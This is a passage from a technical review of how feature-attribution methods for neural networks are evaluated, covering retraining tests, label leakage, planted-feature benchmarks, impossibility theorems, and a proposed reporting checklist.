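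Their case for the new tests is weaker than their case against ROAR. They expected, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients would do best, and they treat that result as a sign that the tests work. But the tests fill removed pixels with the same reference that Integrated Gradients uses, which favours it for the reason shown in the three-region example. The advantage could be especially large on handwritten digits. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, so the test keeps mostly pixels from the strokes. A map that copied the brightness of the image would also keep the strokes, so it would be a useful control.

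A test that keeps pixels may also be too easy. Hooker and colleagues tried one in their supplementary experiments, and all the methods scored within a narrow range, so the test hardly distinguished them.

### Blurred maps do better

Retraining tests also favour attributions with a certain shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from bird photographs, without using any attribution. Each figure is the accuracy of a retrained network, so a lower figure counts as better.

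| Share of the image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

In a removal test, selecting a whole head would look like a far better attribution method than selecting scattered pixels, because a network can reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing head. Yet neither selection contains any information about the model.

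Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before running ROAR. The blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about the model. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal percentages. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant designed to remove other biases. Without blurring, the smoothness of a method's maps predicted most of the variation in its score, with R² between 0.82 and 0.95.

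The theory behind this argument has a gap, because blurring can make existing information easier to use even though it can't add any, as removing grain from a photograph does. Some of the improvement could therefore be a real gain in locating the important regions. The comparison between scattered pixels and a rectangle is better evidence of bias, because it contains nothing to improve. Many of the 81 differences were also small.

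The same bias may explain part of Grad-CAM's success, since its maps consist of large, smooth areas. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, and that smoothing that method's maps nearly closed the gap.

### Label leakage

An attribution can also reveal the correct answer through its choice of features. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled*. It affects methods that compute a separate attribution for each class, such as LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, when the experimenter asks for the attribution of the true class.

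Suppose each patient's notes contain two features, one that points towards readmission to hospital and one that points away from it. With both features, the model gives readmission a probability of 50%. With only the first it gives 80%, and with only the second, 20%. The attribution for the true class ranks the first feature highest for patients who were readmitted and the second feature highest for those who were not. If a test keeps only the top-ranked feature, the model gives every patient's true outcome a probability of 80%. One feature appears to predict better than two because the experimenter used the outcome to select it.

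Jethani and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a method has access to the true label, and report that it does happen with popular methods on clinical data. Using the model's predicted class instead prevents the leak on average, but a single attribution can still make that class look more certain than it is by leaving out the evidence against it. In their example, a note reads "denies chest pain", and without the word "denies", the patient's chance of readmission might appear to be 80% instead of 55%.

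They propose methods that try to preserve the probabilities of all classes at once. In the readmission example, no single sign would do this, so a user would need to see both. A doctor deciding on treatment would probably want both. But if someone asks only what counted in favour of the prediction, a class-specific attribution can answer correctly.

Retraining allows another kind of leak because the new network can learn the label from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method removes a digit-shaped area, for example, the shape of the hole shows which digit was there. Jethani and colleagues avoid this by training one evaluation model on inputs with random features missing and using it for every attribution method, so that it never learns the pattern of features that a particular method removes. In the basic form of their test, this model predicts the labels in the data, so its scores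 still reveal more about the data than about the original model.

### Planting an answer the model must use

The most direct test gives the model a feature it must rely on. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. According to Zhou and colleagues, a trained network could classify the backgrounds alone with high accuracy, so an attribution counted as correct if it highlighted only the background.

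That conclusion doesn't follow, because the animals still matched the labels too, and a network doesn't have to use every feature that correlates perfectly with the labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, and both together. An attribution that highlighted the dog could therefore have been correct.

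Their own design leaves a planted alteration as the only feature that can predict the label. They took photographs of two bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them. They then altered one area of every picture in the positive class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. A network that does not use the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, and the chance that it would reach 95% on 200 test pictures by luck is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

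If each picture keeps its original label with probability r, a network's expected accuracy without the planted feature is at most max(r, 1 − r). Accuracy well above that limit shows that the network uses the feature.

The correct region also has to include places where the feature is missing. If the top of a picture has a watermark only in the positive class, a network can label a picture negative because the top is blank, and an attribution that highlights the blank area is right. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the share of the total absolute score that falls within the whole area where an alteration could occur:

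attribution share = Σ |scores inside the area| / Σ |all scores|

They trained 100 networks, each with a random pair of similar species and one of five kinds of alteration. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, the share should be close to 100% for any sound method, but none of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% where the altered area covered 40% of the picture. Spreading the scores evenly would have given 40%.

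The methods usually detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the label. This is understandable for methods like LIME that hide parts of the picture, because covering a watermark can change the output, but covering a blank area doesn't create a watermark. A user could easily misread the resulting attribution as evidence that the network relied on something else in the picture.

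The attribution share should also rise during training, as the network comes to rely on the planted feature. It rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, even when the networks depended on them equally. This is a serious weakness, because people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

The networks certainly used the planted features, but a low attribution share doesn't mean that a user would miss them. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of an image, and each of its pixels scores 1 while every other pixel scores 0.05. The watermark would stand out clearly on a map, but its share of the total would be only 51%, because the many small scores elsewhere add up. Also reporting how much the top-scoring pixels overlap the watermark would distinguish this case from a real failure.

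In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept some of the original information by raising r above 0.5. They then used Shapley values computed from the network's accuracy to set a minimum for the planted feature's share. For a perfect classifier this minimum is 1.5 − r, so at r = 0.7 the share should be at least 80%. Most methods did not follow the expected range. This result is less damaging, because those Shapley values divide up accuracy over a whole dataset, while an attribution divides up one prediction, so the two need not match even when the attribution method is SHAP.

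### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues used the same approach on beer reviews. They labeled each review positive or negative at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles.

They then examined the network's attention weights, which many people interpret as an attribution. Articles received 8.6% of the attention and made up 7.9% of the words, so the weights barely favoured them. This is probably because the network had already mixed information from neighbouring words before it computed the attention. Information about "the" could therefore be available at the position of "bottle", and the weight on that position would be a poor guide to which word mattered.

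In another version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were chosen at random for the review. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received an average of 12.0% of the attention over 11 training runs, and the useless ones received 12.6%. The results varied widely between runs, so a clear pattern in one trained network could easily be due to chance in its starting weights.

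Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select some of the words and then classify the review from those words alone. This guarantees that unselected words can't affect the final classification, but the classifier may ignore some of the selected words. The selections were almost perfect in the simpler task. In the version with useless articles, the models sometimes selected them and missed useful ones, especially when they learned to select words through reinforcement learning.

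### Triggers, grids and annotated regions

Planted triggers can provide a known answer for single predictions. An experimenter trains a network to label a picture "boat" whenever it contains a certain sticker. If the network labels a photograph "dog" without the sticker and "boat" with it, the sticker caused the change. This doesn't prove that the network ignored everything else, since the sticker might work only against some backgrounds. The test also compares the picture with the same picture minus the sticker. An attribution method that instead compares it with a black image may reasonably give some of the credit to other parts of the picture.

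Grid tests need no special training. The experimenter combines four photographs of different classes into one picture and measures how much of the attribution for "cat" falls on the quarter with the cat, where chance would give 25%. But an ordinary network computes its "cat" output from all four quarters. A dog in another quarter may lower the probability of "cat", and attribution to the dog would then be correct. To make the answer certain, the experimenter has to disconnect the "cat" output from the other three quarters, which changes the network.

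Tests with annotated regions offer less certainty, because a person marks where the evidence should be and the model may not use it. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used such regions to test whether larger models get better attributions. They compared 11 image classifiers with between 7 million and 303 million weights, using five attribution methods and three datasets. Two datasets contained chest X-rays on which annotators had marked signs of disease, and the third contained photographs of cats and dogs. If the marked region contains n pixels, their main measure is the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it.

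In most comparisons, larger models did no better than smaller ones. On the pet photographs, for example, Integrated Gradients placed 35% of its top pixels on the animal for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, which has almost four times as many weights. The animals covered 30% of the average picture, so a random map would have scored nearly as well.

The results were lowest for X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the marked region covered only 1.4% of the image on average. Depending on the model and method, between 0.9% and 3.3% of the top pixels fell inside it, which is close to chance. Yet most of the models were fairly good at the diagnosis, typically ranking a diseased lung above a healthy one about 86% of the time. They may have relied on something outside the marked region, such as a chest tube that shows a patient is already under treatment, or the attributions may have missed what the models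 used. Planting a mark in the same X-rays, with randomly assigned labels, would show whether the methods can find such a small region when a model certainly depends on it.

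## What an attribution can establish about a model

Unlike an experimenter who has planted a feature and can check the attribution against it, a user wants to infer what the model does from the attribution. For example, a loan applicant who sees a positive score for income may want to know whether earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores from a large group of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

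### Two models with the same score

Suppose a model predicts how many extra tonnes a field will yield from x bags of fertiliser. A farmer used 3 bags, and the reference input is no fertiliser. Two possible models are

A(x) = x

B(x) = 4x − x²

Models A and B both predict a gain of 0 for no fertiliser and 3 for 3 bags. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 3 − 0 = 3, so every complete method gives the same attribution for both models. But a fourth bag would raise A's prediction to 4 and lower B's to 0.

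The table adds two more models.

| Model | Score at 3 bags | Slope at 3 bags | Prediction for 4 bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4x − x² | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| The smaller of 1.5x and 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3x − x² | 0 | −3 | −4 |

All four scores are correct as comparisons with using no fertiliser, but they don't determine what happens when the farmer adds a little more. In the last row, a farmer might take the zero to mean that the amount of fertiliser doesn't matter, although one more bag would reduce the harvest by 4 tonnes.

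### The premises of the theorem

The theorem applies only if the class of possible models is rich enough to contain, for any behaviour near the input that the user is asking about, a model that behaves that way there and continues as a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them a user can get the slope by dividing the score by the feature's distance from the reference. The reference, or at least some of the reference values if there are several, must also lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. An all-black image or a training dataset nearly always meets this second condition.

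The method must be complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. This extends the fertiliser example to models with many features, because a model can ignore every feature but one, and the ignored features then score zero. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal sampling meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional sampling but haven't proved one.

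The remaining premise is about the user, who has to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "rising near this input" and "falling near this input", from the attribution alone. The user may apply any rule, including a random one. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its success rate on the worst model of each kind. They call one rate specificity and the other sensitivity, and prove that

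specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The fertiliser models show why. If the farmer answers "rising" with probability p on seeing a score of 3, the answer is right for A with probability p and right for B with probability 1 − p. The two rates add up to 1, as they would if the farmer tossed a coin. The general proof constructs such a pair of models for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from a score, but it doesn't explain why methods disagree. In the models that the proof constructs, all complete and linear methods agree. Some later papers describe the theorem differently. Sarpong and Commey, for example, present it as proof that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a kind of faithfulness, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

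The theorem as stated covers only features with a continuous range of values. Bilodeau and colleagues also apply it to Liu and colleagues (2021), who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule for cancer trials had no effect on survival. Because such a rule is either in force or not, this case needs a separate argument, which a simple example provides. Suppose either of two rules alone changes the result by 1, but both together leave it unchanged. Both rules have a Shapley value of zero, yet dropping either one when both are in force changes the result.

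### Worst cases and ordinary cases

This is a worst-case result, like the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, so it does not show how often a score misleads people about the models they use.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that a complete method's score and the slope have different signs for 25 to 50% of these models if the average nth power of the reference values is between ½ and 1. With n = 2 and reference values of 0.8 and −0.8, equally likely, the signs differ for 31% of models. However, the proof also needs the reference values to average zero, a condition missing from the stated result. If 0.8 is the only reference value and n is still 2, the signs differ for 2% of models.

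The researchers used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether higher or lower values gave the larger average output. They then tried to predict this from the feature's attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

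Part of this result comes from how the experiment used the scores. It counted a score above some threshold as a prediction that raising the feature would raise the output. This rule can fail even for linear models, as in the earlier loan example, where a below-average income scored −2 although more income would raise the output. Dividing that score by the income's distance from the reference would have given the right slope. Consistent with this, Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average as its reference than with each feature's minimum, where the distance is never negative. The experiments are good evidence against using a score's sign to decide whether to raise or lower a feature, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information about trained networks.

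### Why the gradient is different

The gradient at 3 bags is 1 for A and −2 for B, so it distinguishes the two models. It isn't complete, and it depends only on the model's behaviour right around the input, not on the rest of the range from 0 to 3 bags. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a small enough change in a feature from models that are not. Methods that are both complete and linear fail at this task however small the change.

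What counts as a "small enough" change in the proof depends on the model. For example, f(x) = K(x − 3)² has zero slope at x = 3 for every K, but moving x from 3 by 0.01 changes the output by 0.0001·K, which can be arbitrarily large. No single size therefore works for all differentiable models. A user can't tell this function from a constant by its gradient at 3 unless they know a limit on how fast the slope can change.

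### When an explanation is informative

This condition is central to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start from the class of models that a user considers possible before seeing any explanation. F_predict contains the models in this class that give the observed prediction for x, and F_explain contains those that also give the observed explanation. An explanation is informative if

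R(F_explain) < R(F_predict)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. To compute it, draw n data points, label each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and find the function in the class that matches the labels best:

R(F) = average of max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ labelᵢ · f(xᵢ)

An explanation that only repeats the model's prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out no models beyond those the prediction already rules out.

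By this definition, the gradient is uninformative when the model could be any polynomial. Suppose the output at x = 0 is 0 and the slope there is 1. The polynomial x + c·x² meets both conditions for every c. At x = 0.1 it equals 0.1 + 0.01·c, which is 0.5 if c = 40 and −0.5 if c = −60. Polynomials of higher degree can likewise fit random labels at any number of points while keeping their outputs between −1 and 1, as the result requires. The gradient rules out many polynomials, but those that remain can fit random labels as well as the full set could.

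The gradient becomes informative if its size is limited and it can't change by more than β per unit of distance. With one feature, the second limit implies

|f(x) − f(x₀) − slope · (x − x₀)| ≤ ½β · (x − x₀)²

If β = 2, the output at 0.1 must lie between 0.09 and 0.11, so the gradient limits what the output can be at nearby inputs. Limiting the size of the slope isn't enough without also limiting how fast it changes. The gradient is also uninformative for functions that must stay close to a straight line but can have ripples of any steepness.

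The limit β also determines how far a user can trust the gradient. A slope s keeps its sign for a distance of at least |s|/β. Model B has a slope of −2 at 3 bags and β = 2, so the guarantee extends one bag in each direction, and B does turn at 2 bags. For the earlier function x + 0.01·sin(100x), the slope at zero is 2 but β is 100, so the guarantee covers a distance of only 0.02. Both gradients count as informative because the definition requires only some fall in complexity, however small. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

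They prove similar results for SHAP with marginal sampling, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores for x depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can fit random labels using leaves so small that they affect neither of these. If the depth is limited, fitting enough points uses up all the leaves and restricts the average output, so the scores become informative.

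The paper concludes that users can't deduce anything tangible from current explanations unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This conclusion goes further than the proofs. By the paper's definition, SHAP is also uninformative for models that add up one deep tree per feature, although it calculates each feature's contribution to such a model exactly. An applicant who learns that income added 0.3 to the output, compared with the average applicant, has learned something true and new about the decision. The explanation counts as uninformative because it doesn't restrict the model's predictions for other people enough to lower the complexity. Günther and colleagues reply that explanations are very hard, perhaps impossible, to judge formally if each is considered in isolation.

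### Choosing by task or by axiom

Like Krishna and colleagues, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task before choosing a method. For the farmer, the gradient suits a question about adding slightly more fertiliser, and Integrated Gradients suits a question about the gain from the 3 bags already used. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) supports this position with the history of three kinds of explanation. In each case, researchers introduced a method in a simple setting, later tests cast doubt on it, and further evaluations contradicted one another.

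Jain and Wallace (2019) found that they could shift a model's attention weights to an irrelevant word and get almost the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that changing the weights separately for each example didn't produce a real alternative model. When they trained one for the whole dataset, its weights differed less from the originals. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) then argued that these studies had tested only one type of language task, and that attention explains more in others.

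Choosing a method by task is difficult because many users don't have a precise task. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions, and no attribution method comes with a guarantee for that purpose. Even a method suited to the task can fail. Gradients are designed for small changes, yet they did no better than guessing on the image datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way for users to know in advance whether a method will work unless they have strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

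Sarpong and Commey prefer to compare methods by their axioms. An axiom is a proven property of a method, so unlike a good benchmark score, it holds for every dataset. It can also be what the user needs. For example, a bank that divides a 40-point drop in a credit score among 14 columns may need the parts to add up to 40, and completeness ensures that they do.

But common axioms don't single out one method. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, and both give zero to features the model ignores, yet they gave (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) for the recipe. Completeness is also one of the premises of the impossibility theorem, so users who choose a method for this axiom give up any guarantee about small changes.

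Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that these three axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any method satisfying them has the form

attribution = gradient · (input − reference) + remainder

For a linear model the remainder is zero, and under an extra continuity condition it is small when the model is nearly linear. They suggest the known problems of gradient × input may therefore affect all such methods. This is doubtful for strongly curved models. For example, for B at 3 bags, gradient × input is −2 · 3 = −6, while every complete method gives 3, so the remainder is 9.

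Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other two axioms. It defines attributions for very simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and then builds up the attribution for any continuous model by adding boxes together. For two features between 0 and 1, their introductory version gives

score₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

which is the average output when x₁ stays fixed and the other feature varies. Other choices for the boxes lead to other methods, including several existing ones, so users still have to justify the starting point. Dropping the axioms has a cost too. For f = x₁, this version gives x₂ a score of ½, although the model ignores it.

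### Restricting the model or testing it directly

Günther and colleagues' results support using models simple enough for their attributions to be informative instead. A developer could limit the depth of a decision tree or the curvature of a network, which is how fast its gradient changes. They cite work showing that image classifiers can have low curvature and still be accurate. If the model can't change, the developer could certify that the gradient is stable within a given distance of the input. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with such a certificate is informative even for models with no overall limit on curvature, as long as the gradient's size is limited.

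Someone has to establish those limits, and sampling nearby inputs can only show that a proposed limit is too low. The restrictions may also reduce accuracy, and very simple models can make attributions unnecessary. A tree of depth three, for example, has at most eight leaves, so people can read it directly. Using a smooth model does not solve the problem with complete methods either. The slopes of A and B change by at most 2 per bag, yet both still get a score of 3.

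The most direct approach is to change the feature and run the model again. One query at 4 bags would tell the farmer what the model predicts for a fourth bag, which the score of 3 could not. More queries can check a whole range. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit, and the user wants to know whether it moves by at least ε anywhere in a range of width δ. If it does, it also differs from its starting value for some distance around that point, up to ε/L on each side. Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting the change with n random queries as

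1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ten queries succeed 99.4% of the time. If the largest change is at the edge of the range, only one side counts, and the success rate drops to 89%. The test never raises a false alarm, because a feature with no effect in the range never changes the output. Knowing L doesn't give complete and linear methods the same ability.

The number of queries a direct test needs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect of this size from ten pixels with more than 90% probability takes about 20,000 queries. By the same calculation, twenty pixels would take about 200 million. Direct tests also require access to the model, which a loan applicant rarely has, and the altered inputs may be unrealistic.

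An attribution can also supply a hypothesis to test. A developer examining the newsgroup classifier would have had little reason to check the word "Posting" before the attribution highlighted it. The developer could then delete the word from a few hundred posts and count how many predictions changed. An attribution used this way can be useful even without any guarantee, because the test will expose a wrong hypothesis.

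### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist, for authors and reviewers, of ten items that any study using attributions should report. No standards body has adopted it.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the number explained, such as a logit or a probability |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and the form of the displayed scores, such as signed or absolute |
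| R3 | The reference input or the distribution of references |
| R4 | The replacement for absent features, or the neighbourhood |
| R5 | The path, or the procedure for sampling feature sets |
| R6 | The axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't |
| R7 | The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the estimated error |
| R8 | The result of a randomisation test |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of robustness |
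| R10 | The known problems that may apply |

This would resolve many of the ambiguities described so far. A reader could tell whether a LIME kernel width of 0.25 meant σ or σ², and whether two conflicting attributions were computed for the same output and with the same reference.

The checklist includes two examples, a tree model for credit risk and Integrated Gradients on an image classifier. Each fits in a paragraph, so following the checklist takes authors little work. Both are incomplete, however. The credit example includes a measure of faithfulness but none of robustness, and neither example specifies whether the displayed scores keep their signs, which can determine the result of a randomisation test.

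Full reporting doesn't extend what a score can establish about a model. The reports for fertiliser models A and B would list the same reference, axioms and score. The faithfulness results in R9 could also be the same, because deleting the fertiliser lowers both predictions by 3. They would differ under infidelity, another measure that the checklist accepts. Infidelity is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict the effect of random changes to the input. With changes of standard deviation 0.1, it is 0.04 for A and 0.25 for B. The values differ because measuring infidelity involves running the model near the input, which tests its behaviour directly.

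The ten items also omit how many settings the researchers tried. A developer could compute attributions with ten different references, publish only the most convenient attribution, and still complete every item truthfully.
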